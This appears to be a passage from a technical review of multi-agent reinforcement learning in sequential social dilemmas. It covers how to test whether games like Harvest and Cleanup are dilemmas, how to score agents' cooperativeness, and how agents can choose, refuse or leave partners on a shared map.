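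The definition has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, the requirement that two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. Suppose that C(3) were 20 instead of 24. All the conditions would still hold, but four cooperators would earn 80 in total, while three cooperators and one defector would earn 3 × 18 + 30 = 84. A mechanism that turned the last defector into a cooperator would therefore lower the group's total.

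*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the stricter test, which requires total welfare to rise with every additional cooperator. Commons Harvest and Clean Up passed. A third game seemed designed to reward individuals for putting themselves before the group, but it failed because total welfare was highest when one player defected. This suggests that a designer's intentions are not enough to establish that a game is a dilemma.

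### What the test compares

Researchers can't work out by hand which policies in a spatial game are cooperative, so Hughes and colleagues trained cooperators and defectors by changing the game during training. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from taking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. The Schelling diagrams showed that both games were dilemmas.

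A selfish agent may do better than a free-rider that cannot clean. If nobody cleans the river in Cleanup, everyone earns zero, leaving aside the fines that agents can impose on each other. An agent that cleans alone earns at least zero, and more if it eats any of the resulting apples. Defecting therefore has no advantage when nobody else cooperates, so the definition's fear condition fails. Judging by its rules, this version of Cleanup resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent wants to free-ride if others clean but has reason to clean if nobody else will. Some cleaning by selfish agents would therefore be weak evidence that a mechanism meant to promote cleaning works.

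*OpenSocialJax* (2026) created cooperators and defectors by prompting the language model GPT-6-Luna to play versions of Cleanup and Harvest, both of which met the conditions for a dilemma. The prompts were identical except that cooperators were told to care about the group's total and give up apples for it, while defectors were told to care only about their own score. Defectors could still clean the river if they judged that this would raise their own score, so the comparison avoids the artificial free-rider. But it classifies agents by the motive they were given, not by what they do, and its curves depend on how well the model plays.

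Plotting a single pair of curves also treats the agents as interchangeable. If one agent stays near the river and another near the apples, average returns can hide that only one of them faces a dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states the conditions separately for each agent and gives each its own diagram. For example, each agent must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

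*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids sorting policies by counting a Markov game as a dilemma if its price of anarchy is above 1. The price of anarchy is usually defined as the highest total return that any joint policy can achieve, divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. However, equilibria are hard to find on a large map, and a ratio above 1 doesn't show that any agent is tempted to exploit another. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right, and nothing otherwise. Both going right is an equilibrium, and the ratio is 4/2 = 2, but the agents only need to coordinate, since neither could gain by betraying the other.

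### Counting chosen acts

Showing that a map contains a dilemma doesn't tell an agent whom to play with. The simplest way to score an individual is for the designer to pick an act and count it. Hughes and colleagues count the cells of waste that each agent clears in Cleanup. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turned counts of this kind into a running record:

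N = Σᵢ γ^(t−i) nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the score for step i, t is the current step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes older acts count less. In Cleanup, nᵢ is 1 if the agent removed waste and 0 otherwise. A partner that stops cleaning gradually loses its good record, much as a defector in a matrix game can repair its record by cooperating.

Counting the waste cells an agent removes gives it credit at once, even though the resulting apples appear later and somewhere else. But the count also depends on what the other agents do. If the river never fills up, about 500 new cells of waste appear in an episode, or 100 for each of five agents. If one fast cleaner removes 400 of them, an equally willing agent may find little left to clean. An agent that aims its cleaning beam badly also gets the same score as one that never tried.

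Restraint in Harvest is harder to count. Eccles and colleagues found no clear measure of it, so they scored each apple an agent eats by the number of apples near it, capped at three. Eating in a dense patch therefore raises the score, but eating the last apple in a patch does not. An agent that eats nothing scores zero, the lowest possible value, even though it puts the least possible pressure on the food supply.

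Measures of the whole group avoid some of these problems. One measure in Harvest is the average fraction of the episode that has passed when agents eat their apples. Steady eating would give 0.5, but the selfish agents in Eccles and colleagues' study scored 0.1 because they stripped the map early. This score shows that the group failed, but it can't help an agent decide which of the others to avoid.

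A count is even harder to use when agents must decide whether to stay with a partner. Out-for-Tat, for example, requires a threshold that separates cooperators from defectors. An agent that cleared 100 cells is a cooperator if the threshold is 80 and a defector if it is 120. Leibo and colleagues leave the middle cases unclassified, which is reasonable when estimating payoffs. But an agent choosing a partner must classify those cases too, and they may be most of the population.

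### Training a detector

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, replaced the hand-made count with a neural network that estimates how cooperative an opponent is from a sequence of game states. They needed examples of known cooperativeness to train it, so they made their own. First they trained a cooperative policy and a defecting one by changing how much weight the agents' training gave to each other's rewards. Then they mixed the two:

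π_w = w π_C + (1 − w) π_D

At each step, an agent with w = 0.7 samples its action from a weighted average of two policies' action probabilities, with 70% of the weight on the cooperative policy and 30% on the defecting one. Wang and colleagues call w the cooperation degree and stress that it only ranks policies, so a policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

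They trained the detector only on the two extremes, labelled 1 and 0, and tested it on mixtures in steps of 0.1. In both a version of Gathering and a game called Apple-Pear, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation. The agent then responded with a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it had detected in its opponent. When both agents used this method, they reached full cooperation even if both started by defecting.

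The straight line is encouraging, but it comes from mixtures of the two policies the detector was trained on. The detector's output estimates the probability that the opponent is using the cooperative policy, so a value of 0.5 may mean that the opponent is partly cooperative or that the detector cannot classify its policy. An agent that cooperates in an unfamiliar way might get almost any score. In Gathering, the output also depended on how the observing agent played, and Wang and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each of the observer's policies.

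In Apple-Pear, the detector can mistake a defector for a cooperator when the defector has no opportunity to defect. One agent prefers apples and the other pears. An agent earns 1 for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other kind, and loses 0.01 for every step. Cooperators collect only the fruit they prefer, while defectors collect both. An agent standing next to its preferred fruit will collect it under either policy, so a defector there looks like a cooperator. In this experiment, the mistake helped both agents move towards cooperation. With partner selection, it could let a defector build a good record by starting next to its preferred fruit.

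The detector is also slow to register a change in an opponent's policy. In Gathering, it examined the last 50 states, and the agent moved its estimate only 2% of the way towards each new reading. Even if the readings changed as soon as an opponent switched policy, the estimate would take about 35 steps to move halfway to the new value. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when opponents switched often. An agent could take advantage of this delay by cooperating until it had a partner and then exploiting that partner before the estimate reflected the change.

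### Comparing a partner with a reference policy

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, ask what a partner gains by departing from cooperation. They train two reference policies in advance, one to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and the other to maximise only the agent's own. During play, their agent compares each action of its partner with what the cooperative policy would have done in the same state. The difference is the partner's debit for that step:

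D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, π_C(s))

Q is the *partner's* expected return if it takes the given action now and both agents cooperate from then on. The agent adds each debit to a running total W and cooperates while W is below a threshold. Once W crosses the threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy for k steps, choosing k so that the partner loses more than it gained. The agent then resets W and returns to cooperation.

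They tested this in Coins, a game on a 5 by 5 board. Each player has a colour and gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A partner that takes such a coin when the cooperative policy would have left it gains roughly 1 point, so W rises by about 1. A partner that walks to its own coin by a different route of the same length gains nothing extra, so W doesn't change.

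That second case turns out to be crucial. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their agent with one they called Grim, which defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner's action differs from the cooperative policy's. The results for Coins were:

| Strategy | Average return when playing a copy of itself | Return against a defector, compared with what a defector would get there | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of defecting |
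|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Running total of gains | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two Grim players scored no more than two defectors, because each mistook the other's harmless deviations for defection. Any method that scores actions by whether they match a model of good behaviour risks the same mistake. The agent that added up gains scored nearly as much when playing a copy of itself as two unconditional cooperators did, and it was the only agent whose partner scored more by cooperating than by defecting.

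Estimating the gain is demanding, though. For each deviation, the agent simulates two batches of games, one starting with the action the partner took and the other with the action it should have taken, and compares the partner's average rewards. This requires a simulator, and the simulated games must run long enough to include the deviation's consequences. In Harvest, apples in a sparse patch grow back so slowly that a short simulation would miss much of the loss from overharvesting.

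A learned estimate of Q takes less compute than simulation but has to be almost unbiased, because the errors add up. An error of 0.01 per step comes to 5 points over 500 steps, as much as stealing about five coins. The estimate is also likely to be worst for the actions that matter most, because cooperative policies in Coins never take the other player's coins, and a network trained only on their games has no data on what happens after a theft. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a second round of training with selfish and random moves before a learned Q could sustain cooperation, and it was still less efficient than simulation.

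Clumsiness causes a different error here than in a count. A partner that wastes a move lowers its own expected return, so its debit is negative. The published algorithm doesn't stop W from falling below zero, so a partner that had blundered for a while could apparently take several coins before W reached the threshold. W also doesn't rise when a partner harms another agent without benefiting itself.

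Eccles and colleagues point out a further problem with Cleanup. The group does best when some agents clean and others eat, but it doesn't matter which agents do which. If the reference policy has one agent clean the river, that agent will seem to defect when it swaps roles with another, although the group loses nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this by assuming that all cooperative policies work together equally well and divide the rewards in the same way.

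### Learning how an action affects others

Eccles and colleagues propose scoring an action by what it does to somebody else. Their measure, which they call niceness, is

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The formula looks like the one for the debit, but both terms now estimate the *observer's* return. V(s) is the observer's expected return when the other agent is in state s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return after that agent takes action a there. A network learns both from experience, so the designer needs neither a list of good acts nor a simulator. The running record N then adds up niceness over time, as it does for counts.

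In the experiments, one selfish agent played with others that received an extra reward for matching its recent record, so if it behaved badly, they soon did too. Eccles and colleagues ran 100 episodes of Coins to check what the network had learned. The average niceness was −0.35 for taking a coin of the wrong colour and close to zero for everything else, so the network had correctly identified the harmful act without being told about it.

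The score of −0.35 is smaller than the victim's actual loss of 2 points, partly because the network also gives negative scores to steps towards the other player's coin. By the time the agent takes the coin, the observer's expected return has already fallen. More generally, niceness measures an action relative to what the agent usually does. If an agent next to another player's coin takes it half the time, the observer's expected loss is 1 point, ignoring later effects, so taking the coin scores −1 and leaving it scores +1. If the agent always takes the coin, the expected loss is already 2 points, so the theft scores zero.

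This follows from the definition of V(s) as the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's own choices. If the estimates are exact, every agent's niceness averages zero under its own policy, however harmful that policy is. Eccles and colleagues can still use the score because they rate both the selfish agent and its imitators with a single network trained on the selfish agent. An agent choosing among several partners would likewise have to rate them all against a common standard. If it used a separate network for each partner, one that habitually steals could score no worse than one that habitually cooperates.

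One network can be used for every agent only if the agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs, which rules out games with different roles. The network is also unreliable for actions that the agent it was trained on rarely takes. Eccles and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising the imitators for such actions. A potential partner from outside the experiment would not be subject to this penalty, so the network could still be unreliable for that partner's actions.

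Delayed effects are still hard for the network to learn, even though it learns from later rewards. In Harvest, the trained groups nearly exhausted the apples before they held back. Eccles and colleagues suggest that each agent's behaviour affects the others more when apples are scarce, which makes the effect easier to learn. If so, the score is least informative when apples are plentiful and the damage is still easy to prevent.

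In Cleanup, agents with the learned score did almost as well as agents that matched a hand-made count of waste cells removed. In Harvest, the hand-made score led to higher returns and more sustainable eating than the learned one, after less training, despite its strange treatment of agents that eat nothing. Neither kind of agent reached the near-perfect cooperation in Coins that Lerer and Peysakhovich had reported, though Eccles and colleagues had rebuilt the game and don't compare the numbers. They think an agent that switches between two distinct policies gives its partner a much clearer signal than one that gradually becomes less nice. A simple count may well be the better choice for an experiment on a known map, and learned scores become more attractive when nobody can say in advance what cooperation looks like.

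### When the helper cannot be repaid

Scores based on a partner's effect on the observer assume that the two agents are able to help each other. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which this is false. In a circular sequential social dilemma, at least three agents form a ring in which each can help the next one but not the one before. Four conditions define it:

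- An agent's return doesn't depend on how willing the next agent in the ring is to help it.
- Its return rises with the help it gets from the agent before it.
- Its return falls with the help it gives to the agent after it.
- At some level of cooperation, the help is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver.

Their test game, Collect, has four agents in separate rooms where coins of different colours appear. When anyone picks up a coin, the agent of that colour gains 2 points, but an agent that picks up a coin of another colour loses 1 point. Suppose that, besides its own coins, A can reach only B's, B only C's, C only D's and D only A's. If each agent collects one coin for the next, all four end up with a net gain of 1 point. No two of them could achieve this by cooperating only with each other.

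Ordinary Tit-for-Tat fails here. A helps B and gets nothing back from B, so A treats B as a defector and stops helping. If the others follow the same rule, help stops around the whole ring, and D no longer collects for A. A then saves 1 point per round but loses 2. B may have been helping C the entire time, but a niceness score based on A's own return would not count that help.

Le Gléau and colleagues therefore have each agent estimate two graphs, one of who is helping whom and one of who could help whom. The agents judge who is helping whom by comparing each agent's actions with policies trained to serve different agents' interests. A version of Tit-for-Tat then works on the graph, so A's response to B depends on whether agents are still passing help around the ring. These agents did better than purely selfish ones but had trouble identifying the graph accurately, even though they could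 see the whole map and every action.

The pairwise rule from the matrix games, which keeps two agents together only if both cooperated, would also fail in such a ring. At most one agent in each pair can help the other, so the rule would break up every pair, even if one agent gave all the help it could.

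## Letting agents choose partners in a spatial game

A score for each agent's conduct helps only if the agents can act on it. In the matrix experiments, picking or leaving a partner is a separate decision that takes no playing time. In a spatial game, designers must decide which actions count as choosing a partner and when the choice becomes binding. The table lists four designs, starting with one that keeps the choice outside the game world.

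| Design | Choosing action | When the agent is committed | Can the other agent refuse? | How reward reaches the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu before the episode | Pick an agent from a list | When the episode starts | Only if the designer requires consent | The episode's whole return can count as the reward for the pick |
| Gate on the map | Walk to a boat or room and enter | When the agent sits down or the gate closes | Yes, by walking away in time | Through rewards earned after the gate, often hundreds of steps later |
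| Free movement | Step towards or away from others | Never, unless an act such as a beam hit starts an encounter | Only by keeping its distance | Mixed with the rewards for everything else the agent does |
| Leaving a pair or group | Take a "leave" action or walk through an exit | Until it next leaves | It cannot stop the agent leaving, but a new group might turn it away | Through the difference between the old and new group, minus the time spent moving |

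### A menu before each episode

The most direct approach keeps the selection phase of the matrix experiments and replaces the single round with a whole episode. Each agent picks a partner, and the program puts the two on their own copy of the map. A defector that nobody picks then has no access to other pairs' apples. The agents must choose partners themselves, unlike in assortative matchmaking, where the program groups cooperators together.

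*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) uses a similar design in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of five agents picks a partner once, at the start of a ten-round episode, and the chosen agent cannot refuse. Letting agents refuse matters more in longer episodes. In a spatial game, the commitment could last 1,000 steps. A cooperator in Cleanup might spend all of them cleaning for the free-rider that picked it, and if it stopped, its own apples would stop growing too.

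Popular partners also take a lot of compute to simulate. An agent that four others pick plays four extra rounds in a matrix game, but four extra episodes on a map, which gives it far more training than an agent that nobody picks.

Choosing partners from a menu makes it easy to assign credit for the choice. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) shows how in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 32 agents. Each agent has one network for playing and another for choosing, which rates the 31 candidates one at a time. The playing network learns from all the agent's games, but the choosing network learns only from games with the partner it picked, because payoffs from games that other agents started carry no information about its own choices.

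In a spatial game, the network that chooses partners could treat a whole episode as one step and receive the total return as its reward. Discounting within the episode would then not shrink that reward. But the network would get few examples, since a billion steps of play contain only a million 1,000-step episodes. Each reward would also depend on luck and on how well both agents played.

### Requiring both agents to agree

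In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) let agents refuse to play with particular neighbours. They placed 900 agents on a square lattice, each with four neighbours. In every round, an agent decides separately for each neighbour whether it is willing to play, and the two play only if both are willing. The agents never move, so this is a repeated matrix game with fixed neighbours, although Ren and Zeng call it a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma.

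An agent makes the same move against everyone it plays that round, so it cannot cooperate with one neighbour while punishing another. Its only way to target a defector is to refuse to play with it.

An agent earns 1 when both agents cooperate, b when it defects against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. This is a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent facing a defector earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Refusing to play also earns 0, so a cooperator that turns a defector away doesn't change its own payoff but denies the defector b.

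The agents learned to play more with cooperators than with defectors. Early in training, neighbouring cooperators played each other 77% of the time, compared with 45% for neighbouring defectors. By the end, 98.7% of agents cooperated at b = 1.20, but only 29.4% did at b = 1.26. In an evolutionary model without selective interaction, where agents copied successful neighbours, only 54% cooperated even at b = 1.1. Agents in that model also learned differently, so a more useful comparison is with reinforcement learners that could choose their moves but not refuse to play, which did worse than agents that could do both.

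Memory length affected cooperation near the point where it collapsed. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that saw the last four rounds kept cooperating, while cooperation among those that saw only the latest round fell from 64% to 19%.

These agents aren't strictly self-interested, however, because their training signal compares an agent's payoff with the population's average payoff for the move that agent did not make. An agent playing Harvest or Cleanup would have no way of knowing that average.

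### A gated choice: the boat race

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) makes partner choice part of a Markov game, a boat race. Six players cross a river to reach apples on the far bank, then cross back in the next race, for two or eight races. Each boat needs two rowers, so each player has to find a partner.

Each race lasts 300 steps. For the first 65, barriers block the three boats while players walk around and approach each other. A traffic light then changes over 5 steps, the barriers open, and players have 230 steps to row. Once two players are behind a boat's barriers, nobody else can force their way in. Either player can still leave for another boat before sitting down, but a seated player must stay until the boat lands or time runs out, so the first to sit must accept whoever takes the other seat.

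The gates control who rows with whom, but they exclude defectors only weakly. If five players shun the sixth, a defector, they can form only two pairs, which leaves one of them without a partner. Players that fail to cross in time are out for the rest of the episode, so the unpaired player has a strong reason to row with the defector.

In the boat, players can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. A flailing player has a 10% chance per step of moving the boat one cell, whatever its partner does. If the partner is paddling, it loses 0.5 points when the other player flails. Apples on the bank are worth 1 point each and grow back quickly, so a fast crossing leaves more time to eat.

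To check the incentives, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained some agents to always paddle and others to always flail, by rewarding them for their assigned way of rowing, and plotted their payoffs in a Schelling diagram. With three paddlers among the other five players, a paddler earned about 800 and a flailer about 490. When paddlers were rare, flailing earned more. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt, with paddling as cooperation.

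### Choosing by colour instead of conduct

Every player is purple or teal and keeps its colour across episodes. It also wears a badge of four dark or light pixels, which identifies it within an episode but changes between episodes. Colour is easy to see but has no effect on rowing. To use the badge, a player has to notice how its wearer rows and remember this until the next race.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained one learner at a time among 20 agents with fixed policies, ten that always cooperated and ten that always defected. Ten of the 20 were purple and ten were teal. They varied how closely colour matched conduct, from communities where the two were unrelated to ones where all agents of one colour cooperated and all of the other defected. They then tested each learner over 50 episodes with unfamiliar agents whose colour was unrelated to their conduct. A learner that still preferred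 one colour was following a habit from training that no longer helped it.

The experiments used two learning algorithms, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without an LSTM, a type of network that can carry information from earlier steps. Each of these four versions had 44 learners, one for each combination of 11 community mixes, two colours and two numbers of races, making 176 in total.

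Their discrimination index compares choice by colour with choice by conduct:

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

Here PC is the number of times the learner shared a boat with a purple cooperator, TD the number of times with a teal defector, and so on. Suppose it rowed 20 times each with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and 5 times each with teal cooperators and teal defectors. The index is then 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it had rowed 20 times each with cooperators of both colours and 5 times each with defectors of both colours, the index would be −30. Choosing partners at random usually gives a value between −10 and 10.

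| Memory | Races per episode | Average index, first race | Average index, last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without LSTM | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without LSTM | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With LSTM | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With LSTM | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

By the last race, agents with memory relied less on colour, while those without it relied on colour more. More races also reduced the bias. But 4.6 is close to what random choice would give, and no group learned to choose mainly by conduct. The bias rose steadily with the strength of the link between colour and conduct in training, whereas Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected any detectable link to make learners choose purely by colour.

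Their theoretical model shows how much more the learners could have earned by using their partners' conduct. Suppose mutual cooperation gives a reward of 3, cooperating with a defector gives 0, and half of all potential partners cooperate. Over eight races, an agent that always cooperates and ignores its partners' conduct earns 12 on average. An agent that leaves each defector and stays with the first cooperator it finds earns 21. An agent that also watches the other boats, and so knows all the cooperators after the first race, earns 22.5. Over two races the averages are 3, 3.75 and 4.5, so there is much less reason to learn to use badges. The trained agents behaved most like the agent that ignores its partners' conduct.

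Learners from strongly biased communities came close to the highest possible colour index, so the agents were able to get the partners they wanted. The gates therefore worked as a way of choosing partners, and the difficulty was in learning what to base the choice on. One possible reason is that the agents with memory trained on sequences of 100 steps. A player may see its partner paddle early in the 230-step rowing phase and need that information only in the next race, so training on such short sequences gives it little direct practice at remembering a badge for long enough.

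### What the boat race leaves open about the Prisoner's Dilemma

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues chose a Stag Hunt deliberately, because they wanted to study populations where cooperation is common.

With the example payoffs of R = 3, T = P = 1 and S = 0, always cooperating earns more than always defecting once more than a third of potential partners cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, no share of cooperators is enough by itself to make cooperating earn more. Success in the boat race therefore doesn't show that agents would cooperate where they could exploit a cooperative partner.

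The other players also had fixed policies, so a flailer that everyone avoided could not learn to paddle. The experiment therefore could not show partner selection turning defectors into cooperators. It tested whether a learner can recognise good partners, which is only the first half of the process seen in the matrix experiments.

Designers could turn the race into a Prisoner's Dilemma by making paddling tiring and letting a boat with one paddler move almost as fast as a boat with two. A player would then do best to rest while its partner paddled. The designers would need a new Schelling diagram to confirm this, since players that rest might still lose out by arriving late or being disqualified.

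### Moving towards or away from others

In Harvest, agents can already approach some players and avoid others by moving, but the game has no step at which they commit to a partner. An agent that wants to be left alone can only walk away, and if all agents move at the same speed, it may never escape a follower.

In Melting Pot's "in the matrix" arenas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma arena described earlier, players move freely, collect tokens, and choose whom to engage by hitting them with a beam. A hit commits both players, so the target can refuse only by staying out of range. The reward arrives immediately, which makes it easier to learn from the choice than in a boat race. The suite's "repeated" versions, which *Melting Pot 2.0* counts among its two-player games, don't offer this choice because the program draws each pair from a pool of five agents.

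The tokens also make retaliation harder, because an agent has to collect "defect" tokens before it meets a defector and can't swap them at the last moment. Avoiding a known defector may be easier than carrying the right tokens to punish it. An arena could therefore isolate the effect of partner selection better than a matrix game in which Tit-for-Tat is always available. Researchers could also change the payoff table from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma without changing the map or movement rules.

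Agents may also end up among cooperators without recognising anyone. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) models 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to produce a resource that everyone nearby consumes, and crowding lowers everyone's payoff. Each agent uses Q-learning to learn whether to stay or move one patch left or right. It sees the amount of resource and the number of agents on its own patch and the two next to it, but not which agents are cooperators.

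Cooperators produce the resource, so an agent that moves to a richer patch tends to move towards cooperators. When only the cooperators learned, they gathered in dense clusters around the richest patches. Their clustering reached 24.7 on a measure where random placement gives about 1, compared with 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. When Zhang and Zhao removed the preference for richer patches from simplified copies of the learned rules, the clusters disappeared.

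However, these clusters made the population worse off. Total welfare was 2,199 when everyone moved at random, 1,977 when both types learned, and 1,759 when only cooperators did. Total production doesn't depend on where the cooperators stand. Compared with random movement, learning by cooperators alone raised the benefit from the resource only from 2,998 to 3,066, while the loss from crowding rose from 352 to 858. Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the lost welfare. Bringing cooperators together is not enough to raise welfare. The model also can't be used to test whether clustering encourages cooperation, because agents never change type.

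Free movement also changes how many different partners an agent meets, which can affect cooperation even when agents don't choose their partners. When Son and colleagues matched agents at random with their neighbours on a network, sparse networks produced more cooperation than dense ones. On purely random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once more than about a fifth of all possible links were present. A map with separate valleys might produce more cooperation than an open field simply because its agents meet fewer others.

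### Leaving a pair or group

Letting agents opt out of a partnership requires a simpler map than letting them choose partners freely. The designer can add a "leave" action or an exit, and the program then finds the agent a new partner or group. The agent only has to judge its current partner or group, rather than compare everyone in the population.

In a spatial game, though, leaving a partner takes time. If reaching a new group takes 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, an agent loses a tenth of its playing time each time it switches. A mildly disappointing partner may then be worth keeping. A short delay could still be useful, because it also slows defectors that move from one group of cooperators to the next.

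Groups create a further problem, because a cooperator that leaves a defector also leaves the other cooperators. Suppose 80% of agents cooperate and groups of five form at random. An agent's four partners all cooperate with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, compared with 80% for a single partner. A rule that breaks up any group containing a defector would break up about two thirds of groups, and most of the agents in those groups would be cooperators. Agents in groups probably need a more tolerant rule, such as leaving when fewer than three others cooperate, or a way to expel one member while the rest stay together.

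In two recent network studies, agents can leave partners by changing their links one at a time. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), eight language-model agents alternate between a game and a rewiring stage. The program randomly picks either a neighbour that an agent may drop or a stranger it may connect to, so an agent can't seek out a particular partner. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma learn whether to rewire through Q-learning. Agents in both studies change links without travelling, and neither study puts them on a map where they share food.

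### Related studies from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found seven related studies from these two years. None of them has agents that learn to pick particular partners on a shared map, but the search was too small to show that no such study exists. The seven include the network studies, the work by Son and colleagues and by Zhang and Zhao, and the policy-gradient model of Out-for-Tat described earlier, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), which is about matrix games.

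The other two papers are more about where agents move than whom they partner with. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), language-model agents move between locations, and each move counts as altruistic or selfish depending on how it changes the agent's own utility and that of the whole system. Some models were mostly egoistic and others more altruistic, and this held across several prompts. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies independent Q-learning to a Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice. According to its review of earlier models with fixed update rules, some mobility usually promotes cooperation.

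### Rewards that arrive too late

A full boat race lasts 300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 300 steps after a choice keeps only 4.9% of its weight (0.99³⁰⁰), compared with 74% for a discount factor of 0.999.

Delay affects whether an agent looks for a better partner. Suppose an agent gives up 5 apples now to walk to a better partner, who then brings it an extra 0.1 apples per step from step 70 to step 300, or 23 apples in total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those 23 apples are worth only 4.5 now, so the agent does better to stay where it is. With a factor of 0.999, they are worth 19, and the walk is worthwhile.

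Delay also weakens the threat of losing partners. If an agent gains 1 apple by exploiting its partner and is shunned 300 steps later, the loss must exceed 20 apples to deter it when the discount factor is 0.99, but a loss of 1.4 apples is enough when it is 0.999.

Raising the discount factor makes the return depend on many more later events, most of them unrelated to the choice of partner, so the agent needs more experience to detect the effect of that choice. Agents with higher discount factors also defected more in Gathering and Wolfpack.

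Short training sequences can add to the problem. The baseline agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* and the boat-race agents with memory learned from sequences of 100 steps. A reward that comes 300 steps after a choice falls in a later sequence, so the agent can learn about it only through its estimate of how valuable its situation is at the end of the sequence containing the choice. That estimate has to reflect who its partner is.

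Designers can shorten the delay instead. The boat race has apples along the river, so a pair that rows well starts earning rewards before it reaches the far bank. A separate network for choosing partners that takes one step per race would also help, because a reward in the next race would then be one step away instead of 300.

### Keeping a shunned defector away from the apples

Shunning a defector in Cleanup does not lower its return, because any agent can eat the apples. The cooperators may keep their distance or refuse to answer its signals, but the defector can still walk into the field and eat.

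In the invented four-agent game from the discussion of Schelling diagrams, a defector among three cooperators earns 30, compared with 24 if it cooperates too. It still earns 30 if the cooperators shun it while sharing the same field. If a membership rule moves it to a group of three other defectors, it earns 4. Under that rule, an agent that defects gains 6 once and then loses 20 in each later episode, compared with cooperating, provided that the new group has its own apples.

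Agents can also learn to create a boundary themselves. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied a spatial game in which twelve agents harvest a shared food supply. In one experiment, only one agent could fire a beam that temporarily removes others. It learned to patrol a small territory and keep the others out. It covered less ground than the others but earned more, and it generally kept a healthy stock of food inside its territory. The agents without a beam generally failed to harvest sustainably.

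This happens because exclusion turns a common resource into a private one. An owner that leaves an apple to seed new growth can expect to eat the new apples itself, so restraint is in its own interest. Pérolat and colleagues point out that people have developed territories in real fisheries too. But the experiment gave one agent a power that the other eleven lacked, so it does not show what happens when every agent can defend a patch.

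An owner that keeps every other agent out of its Harvest patch isn't selecting partners. A self-interested owner has little reason to let cooperators in, because even a restrained guest eats apples that the owner could have had. The owner would gain from a guest only if the guest contributed something, such as by guarding a second entrance. In Cleanup, a guest that cleaned the river would be worth the apples it ate. Selective territories therefore seem more likely to support cooperation in games where agents need each other's work.

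### Combining partner selection with punishment

A beam that removes intruders also punishes them, so it is unclear whether agents need partner selection as well. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested punishment with and without partner selection in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), someone in another pair (third-party punishment), or both. Each time, the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3.

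An agent that punished a defector lost 10 points and received a reward. When the reward was 7 points, for a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even with partner selection. When it was 12, for a net gain of 2, cooperation became widespread in every version, whether or not agents chose their partners. Partner selection slightly raised cooperation under direct punishment and reduced its fluctuations, but it slightly slowed learning under third-party punishment.

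This seems to conflict with the results of Anastassacos and colleagues, whose agents cooperated through partner selection without any separate punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi did not remove punishment when they tested partner selection, so their agents still punished at random in about 10% of cases while exploring. Their reputation score may also have weakened the effect of partner selection. It adds 1 for each cooperative move and subtracts 1 for each defection over an agent's lifetime. An agent with a score of 100 drops only to 99 when it exploits someone, so others may keep choosing it. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents saw only the last move, so a single defection was enough to replace a good record with a bad one.

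Populations with third-party punishment cooperated more than those with direct punishment, but they ended up with less reward because agents kept punishing cooperators. Populations that combined direct punishment with partner selection had the highest total reward.

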